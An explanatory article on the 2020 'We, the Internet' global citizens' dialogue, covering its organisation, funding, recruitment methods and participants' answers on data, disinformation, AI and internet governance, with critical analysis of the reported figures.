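# We, the Internet: the 2020 global citizens' dialogue on the future of the internet

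## Who organised the dialogue and how large it was

In October 2020, about 5,500 members of the public in more than 70 countries met online or in person to discuss the future of the internet. They discussed digital identity and personal data, disinformation (false information spread deliberately), artificial intelligence, and who should govern the internet. Missions Publiques, a Paris-based agency for citizen participation, started and coordinated the dialogue as part of a longer project called We, the Internet. In each country, a national partner, such as a university or civil-society group, recruited the participants and ran the meeting. On 4 November, before all the countries had finished, Missions Publiques presented preliminary results at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations meeting where the project had begun three years earlier.

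### The IGF and the people missing from it

The UN Secretary-General convenes the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) once a year. Governments, companies, civil-society groups, academics and technical bodies discuss internet policy there, but the forum makes no binding decisions. Max Senges, a Google employee on the project's academic advisory board, said at the 2019 meeting that it is a misunderstanding to think governance happens at the IGF (*Internet Governance with and for the Citizens*, IGF transcript, 2019). He said people exchange ideas there and then go home, where governments make the laws and companies make the products.

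The mix of people reflects multistakeholder governance, in which those same groups share decision-making about the internet, each in its own role. *We the Internet*, an invitation to the American meetings from Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), describes this as a way to give everyone with an interest in the internet's future a say, and adds that organised interests largely drive the process.

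Missions Publiques wanted to fill that gap. In a 2018 workshop proposal to the IGF, the agency and its partner Savoir Devenir praised the multistakeholder model but complained that this "dialogue between experts tends to exclude one core stakeholder", the world's citizens. They acknowledged that companies study the public through market research, but this does not give people a part in decisions. The agency's founder had argued in 2017 that every stakeholder in an international negotiation arrives with an agenda, whereas ordinary people bring knowledge of their own lives, and that an election every five or six years is too weak a link between them and decision-makers.

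Some people at the IGF disagreed that users had no voice. At the same 2017 session, Sébastien Bachollet pointed to existing channels, including a committee that speaks for end users at ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. Senges preferred that parliamentarians represent the public, and 120 of them attended in 2019. These are fair objections to the word "missing", but they weaken the project's main claim less, because neither a user committee nor a member of parliament can report what people with no prior interest in internet policy would think after a day of hearing the arguments.

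### Pilots and workshops, 2017 to 2019

Missions Publiques, then a team of ten, presented the idea at a session in Geneva in December 2017. The IGF's *Towards a Global Citizens Debate on the Digital Future* (2017) is the transcript of that session. The agency's model was a debate on climate and energy it had helped organise in 2015, before the UN climate conference in Paris. Missions Publiques counted 10,000 participants in 76 countries. The method was deliberation, in which people receive information and discuss it with others before they answer questions. Participants spent at least one full day together, at tables with no experts in the room. Participants around the world then answered the same questions in their own languages, so that the organisers could add up the results by region and for the world.

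Shortly before the 2019 IGF, the founder proposed repeating this for the internet, and asked the audience what they would do if they could hear from 20,000 ordinary people on the subject. Vint Cerf, a vice-president of Google and one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, closed the session. He said that learning what users expect would be valuable to businesses as well as governments.

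The organisers planned to hold pilots in 12 countries in 2018, each with 30 randomly selected people. Some groups would test topics suggested by the internet-policy community, while others would choose their own. The full debate was to follow in 2019 in more than 120 countries. The pilots took place in about a dozen countries. At the IGF in 2019, Uganda's partner recalled that many participants had arrived with misconceptions about what the internet is and had lost many of them by evening.

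Missions Publiques ran five workshops in October 2019, before the 2020 global debate. They were held in Brazil, Germany, Japan, Rwanda and a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh, and covered disinformation, digital identity and internet governance. Sources disagree on how many people took part. Digital Watch's *Global citizens’ debate on the future of internet* (2019), an outside report of an IGF session, gives five groups of about 100 people, but Antoine Vergne of Missions Publiques gave a total of 300 participants at the same forum. The organisers aimed to invite about 100 people per country, and Rwanda came close with 98, according to Missions Publiques. If the total of 300 is right, the other four groups averaged around 50.

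The workshops tried out both the topics and the method of the 2020 dialogue. Digital Watch reported that some 53 per cent of participants called the spread of misinformation a problem for themselves and 86 per cent called it a problem for the world, and that they put education first among the remedies. About 40 per cent preferred a few separate digital identities per person, such as one for health and another for finance, to a single identity or a new one for every service. The organisers asked some questions in the morning and again in the afternoon, and more people saw the internet as an opportunity the second time. The workshops also showed a weakness of using one protocol everywhere, because people in the refugee camp were unwilling to put much in writing.

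### Who did what, and who paid

Missions Publiques raised the money, designed the debate, trained the partners and analysed the results. In France and Germany it also prepared and facilitated meetings itself, as it explains in *We, the Internet*. Elsewhere, national partners did this work. They included the University of Fiji, the Agency for Digital Italy, the Internet Society's chapter in Madagascar and the deliberation group Delibera Brasil.

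An advisory board stood above both. It set the main direction, identified the key topics, agreed on "the core controversies to deal with", and supported the process with money and help in kind, according to the final results report, which Missions Publiques published in December 2020, as quoted by Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation. The board's members included Google, Facebook, the German Foreign Office, UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the World Economic Forum, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. Lynn St. Amour, a former chair of the IGF's advisory group, chaired the board. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications and the European Commission were also among the project's global partners. McCarthy, Mahony and colleagues add in *The Pragmatic School of Thought in Open Science* that these strategic partners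 also made up the scientific committee. Two of that paper's five authors worked for Missions Publiques, so it is an inside account.

Google and Facebook helped choose the questions for a discussion that covered, among other things, the data that companies like them collect and the false information that spreads on their services. Backers with that role can shape the results without changing any answers, by influencing which controversies are discussed and which options appear on the questionnaire. Governments had interests too. Simon Kreye of the German Foreign Office said in 2020 that the ministry had joined specifically to look at disinformation and the digital public sphere, the online spaces where people get information and debate public matters.

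Some evidence counts against the idea that the backers shaped the agenda to suit themselves. Disinformation was already a workshop topic in October 2019, and Kreye dated the ministry's involvement to only "the last I believe year or so". The 2020 questionnaire let people answer that society should stop collecting data, an option that an advertising company would be unlikely to propose. When the 2019 participants favoured a model in which all stakeholders, including citizens, would decide jointly on digital identity, Senges said publicly that a co-voting model with citizens was wrong. Senges was speaking personally and not for Google, but the organisers had evidently not cleared their findings with everyone who supported them.

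Any slant in the agenda was probably on governance. Nearly all the backers already belonged to the multistakeholder system, and several welcomed the participants' support for it in 2020. Facebook's Erlingur Erlingsson said the result aligned well with the company's approach, and Livia Walpen, for the Swiss government, said it clearly confirmed the multistakeholder approach. A board with more critics of that system might have asked harder questions about it, but it is impossible to tell without a record of the topics the actual board considered and dropped.

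### From one day in June to many days in October

At the 2019 IGF, Missions Publiques announced dialogues in about 100 countries for June 2020. According to McCarthy and colleagues, citizens and internet governance professionals were both due to meet face to face on 6 June. Because of the pandemic, the professionals' discussion, called the stakeholder dialogue, was held online on 5 and 6 June, and Missions Publiques postponed the citizens' part to October.

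The new date was Saturday 10 October, again a single common day. Participedia gives the original goal as more than 100 countries and more than 10,000 people. The organisers' leaflet, We, the Internet's *Global Citizens’ Dialogue*, already mentions the move to October but gives a higher target of 120 or more countries and over 20,000 citizens in face-to-face meetings. Another announcement from the same year, the IGF's *Village Booth #51 Missions Publiques* (2020), gives much lower figures of 60 or more national partners and at least 60 dialogues on the day.

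The partners also did not all meet on the planned common day. Prasad, Nisha and colleagues (2021), in *The Global Citizens' Dialogue on the Future of the Internet (Fiji)*, date Fiji's meeting to 3 October. An Italian organiser gave 5 October for Italy. The American partner scheduled two four-hour sessions on 24 and 25 October, and on 4 November some partners were still preparing meetings for mid-November. Missions Publiques' project page describes discussions "held on one single day", but that was only the plan. The different dates matter little for most purposes because the groups used the same method, but the preliminary results could not include the latest meetings.

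The change of format was a bigger departure from the original design. In 2017 the founder had argued that such a debate could not happen on the web, because only digitally literate people would take part and visitors to a French consultation platform had spent less than five minutes giving an opinion. About half of the 2020 dialogues took place online. These were live discussions that lasted hours, so the objection about time does not apply to them, but the concern about who can take part online still does.

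### How many countries and how many people

Published figures for the number of countries range from 70 to more than 80. Much of the confusion comes from two numbers that Vergne gave on 4 November, in the session transcribed in the IGF's *Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2020). Vergne said that the citizens' meetings had reached over 70 countries in October, and that the whole process, including the June stakeholder dialogue, had involved people in more than 80. The stakeholder dialogue alone involved more than 80 countries, so the higher figure refers either to the June dialogue or to both events together.

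Missions Publiques later gave different figures for the number of countries. Vergne told the IGF (2021) that the citizens' dialogue had taken place in 80 countries, while the agency's booth at that year's IGF (2021) advertised 70. A later web page lists 80 countries next to 80 partners, which may mean it counts every country with a partner, whether or not a meeting took place there. At least one partner, in a Nordic country, cancelled at the last minute.

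The safest count for the 2020 dialogue itself is "over 70" countries, which Participedia also gives in its account based on the final results report. Missions Publiques' *We will be at IGF 2020 to present the Global Citizens’ Dialogue’s results* (2020) gives the most precise figure, 77, which may well be close to the truth. However, this announcement appeared shortly before the November session, when some meetings had yet to take place and others might still be cancelled, so its figure could include countries that had only planned to take part.

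The numbers of people are easier to reconcile. On 4 November, before the last meetings, Vergne put the total for the whole process at "over 5,000". Participedia's *We, the internet* (2020), which hosts the final results report, gives a final count of 5,708 unique respondents, meaning different people who answered at least part of the questionnaire. The figure of 5,500 participants that Missions Publiques and Participedia use elsewhere appears to be rounded. It is slightly odd for respondents to outnumber participants, since a few people at any meeting would probably leave the questionnaire blank, but the difference of about 200 is minor.

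The quantitative data are based on between 3,513 and 4,503 answers, or roughly 62 to 79 per cent of the 5,708 respondents, so a global percentage from the dialogue does not describe all of them. Participants also worked on some tasks in groups, and for those tasks the unit is the group discussion, of which there were 3,123. That number cannot be converted into a number of people because each table held several discussions during the day.

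The dialogue aimed for 10,000 participants and reached a little over half that number, in about 70 per cent of the planned number of countries. It averaged about 80 people per country, compared with the 100 implied by the plan. Each of the UN's five regional groups still had at least 600 participants. The organisers called it the "largest and most diverse international dialogue on digital issues ever". The words "on digital issues" matter because their own climate debate five years earlier had brought together nearly twice as many people in about the same number of countries.

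## How participants were recruited and how the national dialogues ran

### Criteria and recruitment plans

Missions Publiques wanted each national dialogue to reflect its country's diversity, and it asked partners to make a particular effort to reach minorities and people without internet access. The same six criteria applied everywhere: age, gender, education, occupation, place of residence and how well connected people were to the internet. Partners could add "criteria of national relevance", such as ethnicity or religion, if Missions Publiques approved them.

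Each partner then interpreted the criteria for its own population and wrote a recruitment strategy, which Missions Publiques reviewed before recruitment began. According to Participedia, most partners combined several methods. They contacted existing networks, advertised on social media and sent invitation letters at random, and some put recruiters on the street. Some also arranged for telecommunications companies to give people without internet access a data connection so they could join online.

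### Recruitment in Fiji, the United States, Argentina and Spain

The University of Fiji relied heavily on snowball sampling, in which each recruit brings in more recruits. A team of 25 students, staff and local people went out with invitation letters and enrolment forms. Each of them invited at least three people from different backgrounds and encouraged at least three more to enrol. The university also advertised on its website and on Facebook, and emailed religious, cultural and advocacy groups. After two months it had 350 completed forms. It chose 120 of the applicants by age, region, education, occupation, gender and ethnicity. It called them two days before the meeting to remind them, and 100 came.

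Prasad and colleagues, who organised the meeting, found the snowball method especially effective for reaching people without access to the internet or news media. Missions Publiques most wanted to reach these people, and an online form would have missed them. But people tend to recruit others like themselves, and these chains started at a university. The organisers had almost three applicants for every place, so they could correct imbalances in the traits they had recorded, but not in others.

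The American partner, CSPO at Arizona State University, recruited entirely online. ECAST, a network that runs public deliberations on science and technology, published the call for applicants, *U.S. Dialogues on the Future of the Internet* (2020), on its site. Applicants had to be at least 18 and live within 50 miles of Boston, Washington, Phoenix, Waco in Texas, or the Triangle, a cluster of cities in North Carolina. They filled in a survey about their background, and the organisers planned to choose a diverse group of about 100. The two four-hour sessions would take place on Zoom, and anyone who attended both would receive a $75 gift card.

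The payment was sensible because it gave people a reason to come even if they had no special interest in internet policy. But participants needed a webcam, a microphone and a connection good enough for eight hours of video, so the plan did little to include people who were offline. In its invitation, CSPO also promised to match the diversity of each applicant's city or state, which is a more modest aim than matching the diversity of the United States. The figure of 100 was a target announced in advance and doesn't show how many people came.

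Argentina's partner also aimed for at least 100 people over two online days. Crisafulli, Cejas and Isas Chebaia (2021) write in *Un caso novedoso de participación ciudadana en temas de gobernanza* that they studied official population projections, ran advertising campaigns and took registrations through Eventbrite, a ticketing website. They also publicised the event through the Youth Observatory, an organisation for young people interested in internet governance. They report recruiting the number Missions Publiques required. The percentages they publish for two closing questions both fit a total of 98 respondents, so turnout was probably close to the target.

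Although the dialogue was meant for ordinary citizens, one participant explained in the Argentine questionnaires that their answers about trust in the internet came from their own involvement in internet governance. A single comment cannot show how common such participants were, but advertising through an internet-governance network is likely to attract some.

In Spain, 114 people registered for an online dialogue on 16 and 17 October, and 61 attended. The organisers could not hold a lottery and added "democratic observers" instead.

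### How random the selection was

Participedia classifies the dialogue as both a "random sample" and "open to all", which cannot both be right. Digital Watch described the method in 2019 as deliberative polling, which in its strict form starts with a random sample of the population. According to the IGF transcript, Vergne, presenting the project in 2021, began to say that the organisers "select randomly", then broke off and said that they select groups to represent the diversity of their country.

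The second wording is closer to what happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that studies public policy, uses "random selection" to mean that nearly everyone has an equal chance of being invited. The usual method is a civic lottery in two stages. Organisers first invite a large number of people picked by lot. They then draw the final group from those who accept, so that it matches the population on traits such as age and gender. The OECD concedes that this is not statistically perfect, but argues that it produces a more mixed group than any other way of recruiting.

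Some partners recruited at least some of their participants by sending out letters at random. In Fiji and the United States, the organisers chose among people who had already come forward. Choosing this way can produce the right proportions of women, farmers or pensioners, but it cannot correct for characteristics not recorded on the form, such as free time, confidence in a discussion or strong feelings about technology. When the Fijian organisers asked people why they had come, 84 of the 98 who answered chose exchanging views with fellow citizens and 43 chose passing information to decision-makers. Those are unusual reasons to give up a Saturday, and people who didn't share them probably stayed at home.

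Civic lotteries also end up with volunteers, because most people ignore a letter from a stranger about a day of discussion. This narrows the gap between lotteries and the methods the partners used. But a lottery still reaches people who follow no organisation and have no friend on the recruiting team, and the organisers can count how many declined. The partners' methods can also be defended as practical, since a country without a usable list of addresses cannot easily run a postal lottery. In Fiji, recruiters with paper forms may well have found more people without internet access than letters would have. The 2020 dialogue is best described as a set of diverse groups made up mostly of volunteers, with random invitations in some countries.

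### Who took part

Women made up 51.9 per cent of participants and men 46.6 per cent, while 1.5 per cent chose another answer. The ages were much less balanced. According to Participedia, 39 per cent were under 25, 26.5 per cent were 25 to 34, 14.4 per cent were 35 to 44 and 8.9 per cent were 45 to 54, which leaves about 11 per cent aged 55 or over. Missions Publiques' *What citizens think about the Internet and its future* reported similar figures in November, when some countries had yet to finish, with women at 51.2 per cent and people aged 25 to 34 at 26.7 per cent.

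These percentages probably describe about 4,000 people, not all 5,708 respondents. The smallest UN regional group supplied 15.7 per cent of participants, which would be nearly 900 people out of 5,708 but about 630 out of 4,000. The second figure is closer to the organisers' statement that each region had at least 600. A total of around 4,000 also fits the number of answers to the rest of the questionnaire.

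Of the participants, 65.5 per cent were under 35. Vergne acknowledged in 2021 that young people were over-represented, but added that they are the biggest group in the population. The world's population is young in large part because of children, who were not in these discussions. Among people aged 15 or over, roughly four in ten are under 35.

Students and school pupils made up 38 per cent of participants, and the most common occupations among the rest were white-collar work and self-employment. Participedia also notes that educated people were generally over-represented. The choice of partners probably explains a good part of this. Many were universities, youth organisations or internet associations, which reach students and graduates when they recruit through their own networks.

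Missions Publiques called its final results report *What citizens of the world say on the future of the Internet*. That title is too broad for this mix of participants, although how much the mix matters depends on the question. Suppose that 60 per cent of people under 35 favour some option and 40 per cent of older people do. With the dialogue's age mix, 53 per cent of participants would favour it, compared with 48 per cent in a group where four in ten were under 35. That five-point shift could create a narrow majority, but it would not overturn a majority of 80 per cent. Differences in education and interest in the subject could push answers further in the same direction.

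Participants were spread fairly evenly across regions. Latin America and the Caribbean supplied 25.1 per cent, Africa 23.4, Asia-Pacific 19.4, Eastern Europe 16.3, and Western Europe and other states 15.7. This is an achievement for a discussion of internet policy, which people from rich countries often dominate. But the spread does not match the world's population. More than half of humanity lives in the Asia-Pacific group and about 8 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, so the global percentages give Latin American views far more weight, relative to population, than Asian ones.

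When presenting the first figures at the IGF in November 2020, Vergne cautioned that they were not an opinion poll, because participants answered after receiving information and discussing it. That is a good reason to expect their answers to differ from a poll's, but a day of discussion could not add the views of people who were not there.

### How the sessions worked

The dialogue was a series of sessions, each on one part of the subject, such as personal data or artificial intelligence. According to Participedia, the standard programme had nine sessions. The American partner planned eight, including an introduction and a conclusion, and Fiji held six, so partners evidently divided the material differently.

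Each session opened with a short video in a local language, which gave some background, set out contrasting views and included interviews with experts and members of the public. Participants also had written briefings, a long version to read beforehand and a short one for the day. In Fiji, most people rated the videos and texts as easy to understand, interesting and balanced. Newcomers are better judges of a video's clarity than of its balance, since they may not know which arguments it left out.

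After the video, people discussed the topic in small groups, each with a facilitator. The American plan was for groups of six to eight. Fiji had groups of five, and Argentina had subgroups of ten, mixed by age and gender. For some tasks the group had to agree on an answer, for example on which measures against disinformation were most urgent. Participants also filled in questionnaires on their own. The partners entered the answers into a common web tool built on the survey platform Sphinx, and in Fiji they did this during the meeting.

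The different group sizes affect the global figures for joint answers because those are percentages of groups, not people. A hundred participants would make 20 groups in Fiji but only 10 in Argentina. Unless the analysts corrected for this, each Fijian counted twice as much as each Argentine in these figures.

Partners also disagreed about how much facilitators should know about the subject. In Fiji the facilitators were not experts and were not allowed to answer questions on the participants' behalf, which matches the model without experts in the room that Missions Publiques had presented in 2017. In Argentina, Crisafulli and colleagues wanted facilitators who knew the subject in depth and could mediate, and chose them from advanced students and professionals. These facilitators explained the topic with slides and helped with any doubts, although their training and a guide from the project's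 scientific committee stressed that they must stay neutral.

A knowledgeable facilitator can correct factual mistakes that might otherwise spread around the table, but participants may start looking to that person for the right answer. It is also hard to explain a disputed subject without showing which side you find more convincing. For a project meant to find out what non-experts think, the Fijian rule seems safer, provided that the videos and briefings explain the subject well enough.

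Partners could add a national session on a topic of their choice, and 24 countries, about a third of the total, held one. The IGF session proposal, written before the dialogue, had described these sessions as part of the programme everywhere, with participants also drafting joint recommendations with stakeholders from their country.

The two national sessions with detailed accounts had little in common. Fiji's was a lesson in cybersecurity, a subject the organisers chose because schools, companies and government services were moving online during the lockdown. Participants heard useful advice about safe browsers, antivirus updates, infected emails and protecting their social media accounts, but it gave them nothing to deliberate about.

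The Argentine session covered content moderation and free expression, and was the only part of the country's event with guest speakers. The speakers were a professor, who discussed social networks from a gender perspective, and a maker of online videos. Participants then considered what a moderator can do when a user reports a post. They commented freely on a set of prompts instead of filling in the group questionnaire used in the other sessions. National sessions like this one could make the event more relevant locally, but their results cannot be combined across countries.

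### What going online changed

About half of the dialogues took place online and half in person, and some mixed the two. The online format helped in large countries. In Argentina, Crisafulli and colleagues expected it to bring in people from more provinces because participants would not have to travel to one city.

Some participants had to travel even when the dialogue was online. Brazil's was fully online, but Raquel Gatto of the Internet Society in Brazil told the IGF that some participants had spent hours getting to a church or public centre with a connection. Some went by boat because their home town had no internet. Missions Publiques' *We will be at IGF 2020* (2020) mentions similar problems with in-person meetings, including journeys of up to three hours in Benin and a dialogue that some participants held outdoors in the rain.

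The Brazilian journeys show that the partner reached people without a connection, as the criteria required, but that taking part demanded a lot of them. Someone who takes a boat to join a video call about internet policy is unusually determined, and the results do not include the views of less determined neighbours with the same poor connection. Gatto added that people who are online for only a few hours or minutes at a time deal with information differently from those who are always connected and have time to check facts. This is why access and inclusion came up in the Brazilian debate.

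Online partners also tended to spread the programme over two days, as in Argentina, Spain and the American plan. This is easier on people than a whole day in front of a screen but gives them an extra chance to drop out, which is presumably why the American partner paid only those who attended both sessions. Turnout was 54 per cent in Spain and 83 per cent in Fiji, but the figures are not quite comparable, because Spain's is a share of everyone who registered and Fiji's is a share of only the people whom the organisers had selected and then called. Still, it is easier to skip or leave a video call than to let down a host who is expecting you.

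Participedia reports that people contributed less on artificial intelligence and attributes this to the difficulty of the subject. That is probably the main reason, but tiredness may also have been a factor, because the session came late in the programme, after people had spent hours on data and disinformation.

Language was a barrier in both formats. Missions Publiques provided videos in local languages, and the Latin American partners worked together on Spanish versions of the material. But in multilingual countries other than Canada, partners often used only the dominant language. Fiji's written material was all in English, which the organisers said all Fijians understand, though some facilitators could also speak iTaukei, Fiji Hindi or Rotuman. Using a second language is harder in a discussion than on a form, because people have to follow an argument and reply at once. It can also silence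 some of the minorities the recruitment criteria were meant to include.

The mix of formats makes it harder to compare countries. Brazilians answered after an online meeting and Fijians after a day-long meeting in person, and the partners in the two countries had recruited them differently. If the two groups' views on the internet differ, some of the difference may come from how they met and who could attend.

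## The agenda, and what participants answered

### The programme and the briefing

In the opening session, "Internet and Me", participants discussed how they used the internet and how the pandemic had changed this. They then discussed data and digital identity, the digital public sphere, artificial intelligence and, finally, decision-making, including who should govern the internet. According to *Internet governance with and for citizens*, a Foundation for Science and Technology blog post about the project, the main questions were what to do about disinformation, how to handle data collectively, how to govern AI, and how to make decisions on all of these.

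Two of the nine sessions in the full design were on AI. "Exploring Artificial Intelligence" covered hopes and fears, and "Governing Artificial Intelligence" covered policy priorities. The American agenda, which CSPO published in advance, left out the session on governing AI, and Fiji's shorter programme had only one session on AI. Spain's partner scheduled data and AI on different days, so anyone who came for only one day missed one of the subjects.

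These differences probably explain much of the variation in the number of individual answers, which ranges from 3,513 to 4,503 in Participedia's account. Participants could not answer questions from sessions their partner had dropped, and others left early or skipped questions. The percentages on data and AI may therefore come from different groups of people. Some percentages also describe answers that tables gave jointly.

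*Balanced Information Briefing*, by Horejsova, Borg Psaila and colleagues, gave participants 42 pages of background to read before the dialogue. Most of it is clear and fair, and the section on data sets out the difficulties with each position. On a few other points, the writers took a side. They also told participants that the dialogue was the largest citizen deliberation in history, although the same agency's 2015 climate debate had been larger.

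Participants in Fiji had mixed feelings about the internet. Prasad and colleagues report that 72.7 per cent found it helpful during the pandemic, and about 74 per cent had gained confidence in it over the previous few years. Around 76 per cent described it as a place of freedom and opportunities, but around 70 per cent also described it as a place where privacy is compromised.

### Data and digital identity

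Horejsova and colleagues presented five ways of thinking about data:

- Data is a private resource, which either the company or the person it describes can own and sell.
- Producing data is labour, and people should receive payment for it.
- Data is a reflection of a person, who should control it but should never be able to sell that right.
- Data is like toxic waste, so society should collect only what it strictly needs.
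- Data is infrastructure, like roads, and communities or governments should decide how to use it for the public good.

They also explained why individual control has limits. Someone who shares their DNA reveals information about relatives. If healthy people share their exercise data with an insurer, the insurer can draw conclusions about those who refuse.

When the organisers asked about the advantages and drawbacks of collecting more and more data, 50 per cent of participants called it equally an opportunity and a threat, and 25 per cent called it more an opportunity. Missions Publiques described this as a positive position, which is a little generous because half the participants chose the middle answer. Still, at most a quarter could have called it mainly a threat.

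Asked who should control data, 58 per cent of participants wanted to make the decisions themselves, including whether to sell. 22 per cent wanted a right to access and use data about themselves, and over 15 per cent wanted society to stop collecting data. The most popular answer combined control over data with the right to sell it, as the briefing's model of data as a private resource does, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 58 per cent cared about selling.

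In Fiji, 72 per cent of participants chose control by the individual, including the right to sell data. Yet 45.8 per cent judged the personal-reflection model, which rules out selling, to be right, and participants were unenthusiastic about the idea of data as labour. These results suggest that many who chose individual control did not want to sell their data and were probably attracted by the control itself.

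At the IGF in November 2020, Vint Cerf of Google replied that nobody could use the internet if every service kept asking permission to share each piece of data. "We would probably go crazy", Cerf said, according to the IGF transcript. Some personal information is necessary, such as an address for a delivery. Cerf proposed that people set out their preferences once, in a framework that services would follow, and that companies be open about what they do with the data afterwards.

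This is a good practical objection to constant consent requests, but it does not count against the 58 per cent, because a person who sets their preferences in advance is still deciding. In the version of Cerf's remarks that Missions Publiques published, he also takes the 58 per cent as a sign that many others would rather not have such direct control. The transcript does not include this comment, and the other answers don't support this reading. Most of the remaining participants wanted either a right to their data or an end to its collection, and neither means leaving the decision to companies.

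Concettina Cassa, who had moderated the data discussion in Italy, reported that several participants would let a central agency handle the data that identifies a person, but wanted people to control more sensitive data themselves. They also asked for more transparency and for legislation that goes beyond national borders.

Fijian participants were more optimistic about data than participants worldwide, with 46 per cent calling its growing use more an opportunity than a threat. In the same session, however, 62 per cent said companies should not collect personal data in return for a free service. More participants distrusted the companies that collect their data (56 per cent) than distrusted the government's handling of it (45 per cent). But when they considered who might follow them online, they most often named the state as a problem (53 per cent), ahead of companies and employers (48 per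 cent each).

### Disinformation and free expression

In the session on disinformation, participants rated their own and other people's exposure to it. Missions Publiques found that 36 per cent felt exposed or very exposed themselves, while 57.9 per cent said the same of people in their own country and 51.9 per cent of people in other countries.

A group typical of its country cannot be less exposed to false stories than the country as a whole. These participants were younger and better educated than average, so they may have been better at avoiding such stories, but they probably also spent more time online. A simpler explanation is that people notice false beliefs in others but not in themselves. If so, the 36 per cent figure is probably too low.

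Simon Kreye of the German Foreign Office took the figures as confirmation that disinformation crosses borders. It does, but the question was about who receives it, not where it comes from, so participants could have given the same answers even if every false story they had in mind came from their own country.

In the next task, each table worked as a group to consider six kinds of tools, including new laws, education, and human or technical checks on content quality. The groups rated how urgent each tool was and how much impact it would have, separately for public bodies, the private sector and civil society. Education came first for all three. For public bodies, 69 per cent rated it urgent, useful and likely to have a large impact. Missions Publiques presented this as a share of people, but Antoine Vergne explained in the 2021 IGF session that the ratings were joint answers from tables of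 six to eight.

That format may have helped education win, because a group that has to agree will tend to choose something nobody strongly opposes. A new law or the deletion of posts could easily divide people who disagree about free speech, whereas few people object to teaching users how to check what they read. The briefing may also have favoured education. Horejsova and colleagues discussed the risks of laws and of moderation by platforms, and wrote that deleting problematic content "is not the best solution", but gave no comparable drawbacks for digital literacy programmes. However, the 2019 workshops had already put education first.

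Kreye had not expected this result and found education almost "too soft" an answer, but thought media literacy could still have a large effect. Raquel Gatto of the Internet Society in Brazil said the Brazilian groups were unsure whether education by companies would achieve much, and she connected this doubt with trust and the companies' power. Vergne was surprised that groups had not chosen algorithms or content moderation as the main task for the private sector, since companies control both.

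Participants did not want to leave the work to users, even though education relies on users to do the checking. Asked separately, 76.6 per cent said the technical community should take the lead against disinformation. The organisers defined the technical community as the organisations that manage critical parts of the internet's infrastructure. Their answer is odd given that definition, because a body that manages domain names doesn't decide what appears on social media. Some participants may have been thinking of engineers at the platforms. The least popular answer was that no one should lead.

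Participants also chose whether and how to restrict free expression. According to Missions Publiques, 43 per cent wanted controls that protect people from harm, with the same rules in public and private spaces. Another 33 per cent wanted the rules to depend on the kind of space, with controls in public ones, and 19 per cent wanted no restrictions. Vergne told the IGF that a further 10 per cent wanted complete control of speech. These shares add up to 105 per cent, more than rounding could produce.

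Fiji's shares for the same question add up to 102 per cent, but the cause is easier to find. The percentages match 42, 22, 16, 12 and 8 answers, each divided by 98. That is 100 answers from 98 people, so either two people ticked two boxes or the analysts divided by the wrong total. Something similar may have happened with the global figures. The error is too small to change the order of the two leading answers, and at least four in five participants accepted some control of speech. But Vergne called 43 per cent a majority when presenting the results, and it is less than half. The audience at the IGF session voted on the same question and preferred rules that depend on the context.

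Answers about speech also changed with the wording. Only 16.3 per cent of Fijian participants wanted no restrictions on free expression. Asked who should ensure that online content is accurate, 52 per cent agreed that no one should control it and everyone should be free to say what they like. A person can consistently oppose official fact-checking and support rules against harassment. But Prasad and colleagues also report that most participants wanted bodies such as governments and the United Nations to ensure accuracy, so some people must have agreed with both statements about accuracy.

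In Fiji, 26 per cent of participants wanted total anonymity online and 21 per cent wanted more than users had at the time, while only 19 per cent wanted less or none. This creates another tension, because rules against harassment are harder to enforce when nobody can trace the person responsible.

### Artificial intelligence

The answers on AI date from October 2020, two years before ChatGPT brought chatbots into wide use. Horejsova and colleagues told participants that general AI, meaning systems that can do any intellectual task a human can, was "still more science fiction than reality". They covered only AI that solves well-defined problems, giving as examples voice assistants, film recommendations, spam filters, the screening of job applicants and medical diagnosis.

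The briefing explained that in machine learning, an algorithm finds patterns in a large set of data, and the resulting model uses those patterns to make predictions about new cases. If the data reflects existing inequalities, the predictions will too. It can also be hard to say who is responsible for a mistake, because even experts may not understand how a complex model reached its result. For the discussion on governing AI, participants received eleven policy proposals that an expert group had drafted for UNESCO. The proposals ranged from AI ethics in schools to certification of AI systems and a possible international legal framework.

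The agenda was a lot to absorb in one day. According to Participedia, one of the five main findings of the final results report was that participants felt they knew too little about AI to comment on it. That is a reason for caution about the detailed answers on AI, but the finding is also useful in itself, because it shows that people willing to spend a day on internet policy, many of them students, still felt unprepared after a briefing and a video.

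In Fiji, 55.3 per cent of participants saw AI as equally an opportunity and a threat, 20.2 per cent saw it as more an opportunity, and 18.1 per cent saw it as more a threat. Their answers to specific statements were more pessimistic. Of those who answered, 49.5 per cent expected AI to widen economic divides in a way that could lead to social chaos, and 41.8 per cent expected people to depend on it so heavily for decisions that it would control daily life. In addition, 39.6 per cent thought that people seeking profit and power would direct the use of data.

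Prasad and colleagues conclude that a large proportion of participants saw AI as a threat. Answers to the general question don't support this, because fewer than one in five chose that option, and none of the specific fears quite reached half of participants. The two sets of answers are consistent if many people expected both real benefits and serious harm.

Fijians also favoured expert advice. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that the United Nations should have to hire ethicists for major decisions on AI, 44 per cent agreed for national governments and 43 per cent for regional organisations. In their comments, most said that people need to use AI wisely and that humans should control it. Vergne later presented the support for ethical advice as a lesson for companies that build their business on AI.

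The clearest global result was about the level at which decisions should be made. Choosing the level was another group task, so the percentages describe tables, not individuals. AI ranked highest for decisions at the global level, with 72 per cent, ahead of internet governance at 66 per cent and access at 64 per cent. Participants saw disinformation and data more as regional or national matters. Vergne suggested that this was because disinformation spreads in local languages.

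The briefing may also have influenced this result. Horejsova and colleagues wrote that the internet "makes AI a global thing" and that a coherent approach could spread its benefits better than a patchwork of national ones. They also called for discussions that include industry, governments and users. There are good arguments for that view, but participants who felt they knew too little about AI were likely to rely on what they had just read. The 72 per cent is therefore stronger evidence that participants accepted the case for global decisions than that they reached it on their own. It also doesn't settle what the global rules should be.

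### Who should govern the internet

Participants ended the day by considering which groups should take part in decisions about the internet's future. Missions Publiques reports that 79 per cent agreed to give researchers and academia more power in policymaking than other actors. Vergne described the question differently at the IGF, saying that participants were asked whether each group should be part of discussion and decision-making. By that account, researchers came first among the groups to include, which is a weaker result than wanting them to have more power than everyone else.

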